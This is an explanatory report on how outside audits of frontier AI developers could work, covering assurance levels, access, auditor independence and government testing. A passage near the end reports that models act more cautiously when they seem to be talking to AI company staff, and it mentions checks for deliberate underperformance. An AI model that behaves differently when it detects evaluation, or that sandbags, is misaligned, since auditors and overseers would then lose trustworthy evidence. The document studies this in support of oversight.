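| 2: moderate | Several months, $1 million or more | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, safety documents, decision records, and staff from across the company | The samples are representative and the company is not deliberately deceiving the auditor |
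| 3: high | Several years, several million dollars a year | All models, training data, and relevant decisions and internal messages, with continuous monitoring | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| 4: very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Everything at level 3, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections | Nobody has found a way to cheat that the designers of the checks did not foresee |

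A level 1 audit can find glaring problems, such as a dangerous ability that shows up in standard tests. A level 2 audit can also find carelessness, cherry-picked test results, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined. Level 3 should expose most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs. Level 4 is for cases where the audit's readers have to assume that the company is trying hard to cheat. One suggested use is for governments to verify an agreement on AI safety between the US and China.

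Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI because it matches the best current practice. They recommend level 2 as the near-term goal for the leading developers, whose mistakes could be the most serious because the newest capabilities are the least well understood. A leading developer might be defined as one that had built a system within three months of the state of the art during the past year. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to be feasible by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in protecting trade secrets and standardising their methods. They thought level 3 would be very difficult at that time and level 4 infeasible.

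The evidence is much stronger at level 2 than at level 1. A level 1 auditor relies heavily on what the company says, and some standards in other fields would not count such a review as an audit. A level 2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. Many failures at other organisations, such as the Dutch probation service's swapped formulas, were mistakes that an auditor could have found without uncovering a deception. A level 2 auditor would have a good chance of catching mistakes like these.

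### One claim at each level

Suppose a developer announces that it applied the safeguards its framework requires before releasing a model. The framework requires a filter that blocks requests for help with cyberattacks, and a safety committee must approve the filter's test results before release. The evidence at each level of this hypothetical example is based on the access that Brundage and colleagues describe.

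At level 1, the auditor would need the framework as it stood on the release date, the company's test report, and a written statement that the committee had approved the results. The auditor would also need access to the model with the filter on and off. The auditor could then send the same harmful requests both ways to find out whether the filter works on the version the company supplied. But the auditor would have to rely on the company's word that the committee approved the results in time and that customers use the same version.

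At level 2, the auditor would also need the release checklist, the committee's dated decision, records of any concerns staff raised, samples of the test logs, and the full safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough. The auditor would repeat some of the tests, interview staff, and use statistical signatures to check that customers have the audited model. The auditor might find that the committee approved the results two days after the release, or that the company ran the test ten times and reported the best result. But the auditor could miss a version that the company had built without the filter for one large customer, if that version was outside the sample.

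A level 3 auditor would need records of every model and deployment, a complete history of changes to the filter, accounts of how the company used its computing power, and continuing access to internal messages about safety. With these, the auditor should be able to find the customer's unfiltered version. The auditor should also notice if somebody switched off the public filter a month after the release, though an employee who had tampered with the monitoring might still hide this.

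At level 4, the auditor would also see logs that nobody can alter without leaving a trace, hardware evidence of what was running, and the findings of separate audit teams and surprise inspections. The auditor should then also be able to detect a forged approval date or a hidden copy of the model.

The levels also affect what an auditor can conclude from a missing record. If the company refuses without good reason to hand over the committee's decision, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an "adverse inference", treating the refusal as a sign that the evidence is unfavourable. If the company says no record exists, a level 2 auditor may have trouble checking, but a level 3 auditor could search the company's systems and messages for signs that the committee ever met.

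### Outside checks on developers in 2026

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier auditing as they define it did not yet exist, and they knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and their tests rarely lasted more than a few weeks. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at level 1. METR also read an unredacted version of a related safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable.

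*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators by the autumn, though questions remained about the evaluators' methods and independence. METR and Redwood Research's study of the Hugging Face intrusion was a valuable outside check, but it covered a week of the agents' behaviour and did not examine whether OpenAI had followed its safety policies.

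Governments also test models. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have found safety problems that developers then addressed before release. On 1 December 2026 the UK institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, which reports that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The institute said this supported OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for the two models.

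The conditions favoured the models because their safeguards were off, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The result is still good evidence about their abilities, because the institute ran the test itself on a hardened network in which nobody had planted a way in. It does not show whether OpenAI's safeguards work or how the company responded to the rating. An auditor would need OpenAI's decision records and training logs to find out whether it halted development until it had specified adequate safeguards, as its 2025 Preparedness Framework requires at this level.

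The US government's own testing is much harder to assess. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a framework for officials to vet the most advanced models for national security risks for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary (Newsday, 2026). Lawfare (October 2026) nevertheless described the result as a "de facto" licensing system, partly because the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July.

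ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump in September to publish the framework. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Officials may be testing developers' models thoroughly, but outsiders cannot check what they look for or what happens when a model does badly.

### The White House accord

A voluntary agreement may soon produce more outside audits. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed an accord with Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers of protection:

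1. internal controls on models during training and deployment;
2. an internal team that checks those controls;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

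According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies agreed in December to hire their external auditors by the end of the month. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls in place, so an auditor who starts promptly may have few standards to audit against at first. There is no deadline for finishing the audits. A company could keep its promise to "hire an external auditor" by commissioning either a three-week review at level 1 or a permanent team at level 3.

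### Who pays the auditors

A company that hires its own auditor can also replace it. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, which gave Andersen strong reasons to keep Enron happy.

The paper proposes banning fees that depend on the result, limiting how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, and separating auditing from consulting. Auditors would also have to disclose conflicts of interest, and people would have to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. The paper acknowledges that an auditor might still go easy on a company in the hope of future work. Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could fund audits instead of the company, but the paper reports little evidence on which arrangement works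 best and does not recommend one. It would require someone other than the company to pay from level 3 upwards. At the two levels it recommends for the near term, the company could still pay.

Desai (2026), whose own firm sells AI assurance, asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies, which would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw accreditation from bad auditors. Governments would approve its standards, and most of its authority would probably depend on new laws.

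### Access to people and secrets

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers. At Anthropic, they would have access similar to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports two experts' objections.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he worries that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

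Brundage and colleagues include staff interviews from level 1 and suggest embedded auditors as one way to monitor a company continuously, as US regulators already do at major financial institutions and nuclear power plants. However, their account of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how pressure from inside a company can affect the people checking it. Boeing employees represented the regulator in certifying aircraft, and 39% of them reported undue pressure from management. Outside auditors would be better protected because the developer would not employ them. Separate audit teams, as at level 4, would also make it harder for friendships to influence the result.

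Amodei would let Anthropic redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Edwards still expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board and, in some cases, to regulators. The auditor would confirm that the public summary was fair, and an arbitrator could settle disputes over redactions. This would make unfavourable findings harder to hide, but the public would still have to trust the auditor's judgement.

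Auditors could also leak secrets or have them stolen. Companies already manage similar risks when they let outsiders inspect their finances or test their computer security. An AI developer could require auditors to work on its premises, or divide the most sensitive material among several of them. Technology may eventually let an auditor test a model without seeing its weights, and without the developer seeing the tests. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried such a system, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

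### Too few auditors

Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations that test frontier models for safety probably had only a few hundred full-time staff between them in January 2026. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, since nobody else can audit that role's work. Many people with the right knowledge also own shares in AI companies.

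One proposal is for lead auditors to hire specialist subcontractors, for large accounting and security firms to take part, and for academics to receive extra training. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audit, but other team members could if they disclosed them. This would make more experts available, but a lead auditor who did not understand a specialist's work would have to trust someone with a financial interest in the result. Because there are so few experts, increasing the number of audits could also lower their quality. The proposal therefore includes regular public reports on how many audits the field can carry out, and how good they are, before governments decide what to require.

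### Unsettled criteria

Auditors have no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for assessing frontier AI. They can check whether a developer followed its own framework, but the result means little if the framework's commitments are weak. Better access would not solve this problem. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor could have examined OpenAI's evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy, but would still have had to decide which reading of the framework was correct.

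Brundage and colleagues want auditors to apply outside standards as well, and to choose their own tests. Under their proposal, the general goals of an audit would be fixed, but its methods could change as AI does. This is sensible, partly because developers could prepare for a fixed list of tests. But two competent auditors might then reach different conclusions about the same company. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors agree when they have the same evidence.

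Models may also behave differently with auditors than with other users. Krywko reports that Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who they appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned recognising the person in their written reasoning, but newer ones no longer do. If models also recognise auditors, a good test result may partly depend on who ran the test.

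Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it shows no sign of having detected the check. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that sampling ordinary use does not reveal new problems before they happen, and that the field does not yet know how to solve this. From level 2, Brundage and colleagues include checks for models that deliberately underperform, but these may miss subtler changes in behaviour.

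### False reassurance

People who hear that a company has passed an audit may greatly overestimate how much the auditor checked. The public often believes that a financial audit guarantees there was no fraud, although auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose that each report state its level of assurance, what it left out and the conditions under which its conclusions hold. Those conclusions would lapse automatically if the company made a change that undermined them.

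An audit report that states how long the auditor spent at the company would help the people who read it. Customers who see only the words "independently audited" in an advertisement would not know whether the auditor had spent three weeks there or three years.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. For example, a law might shield developers from lawsuits if they pass an audit. Brundage and colleagues say that broad protection in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. People harmed by a model could then lose the right to sue, and the chance to obtain the developer's records in court, because of an audit that had barely tested the model.
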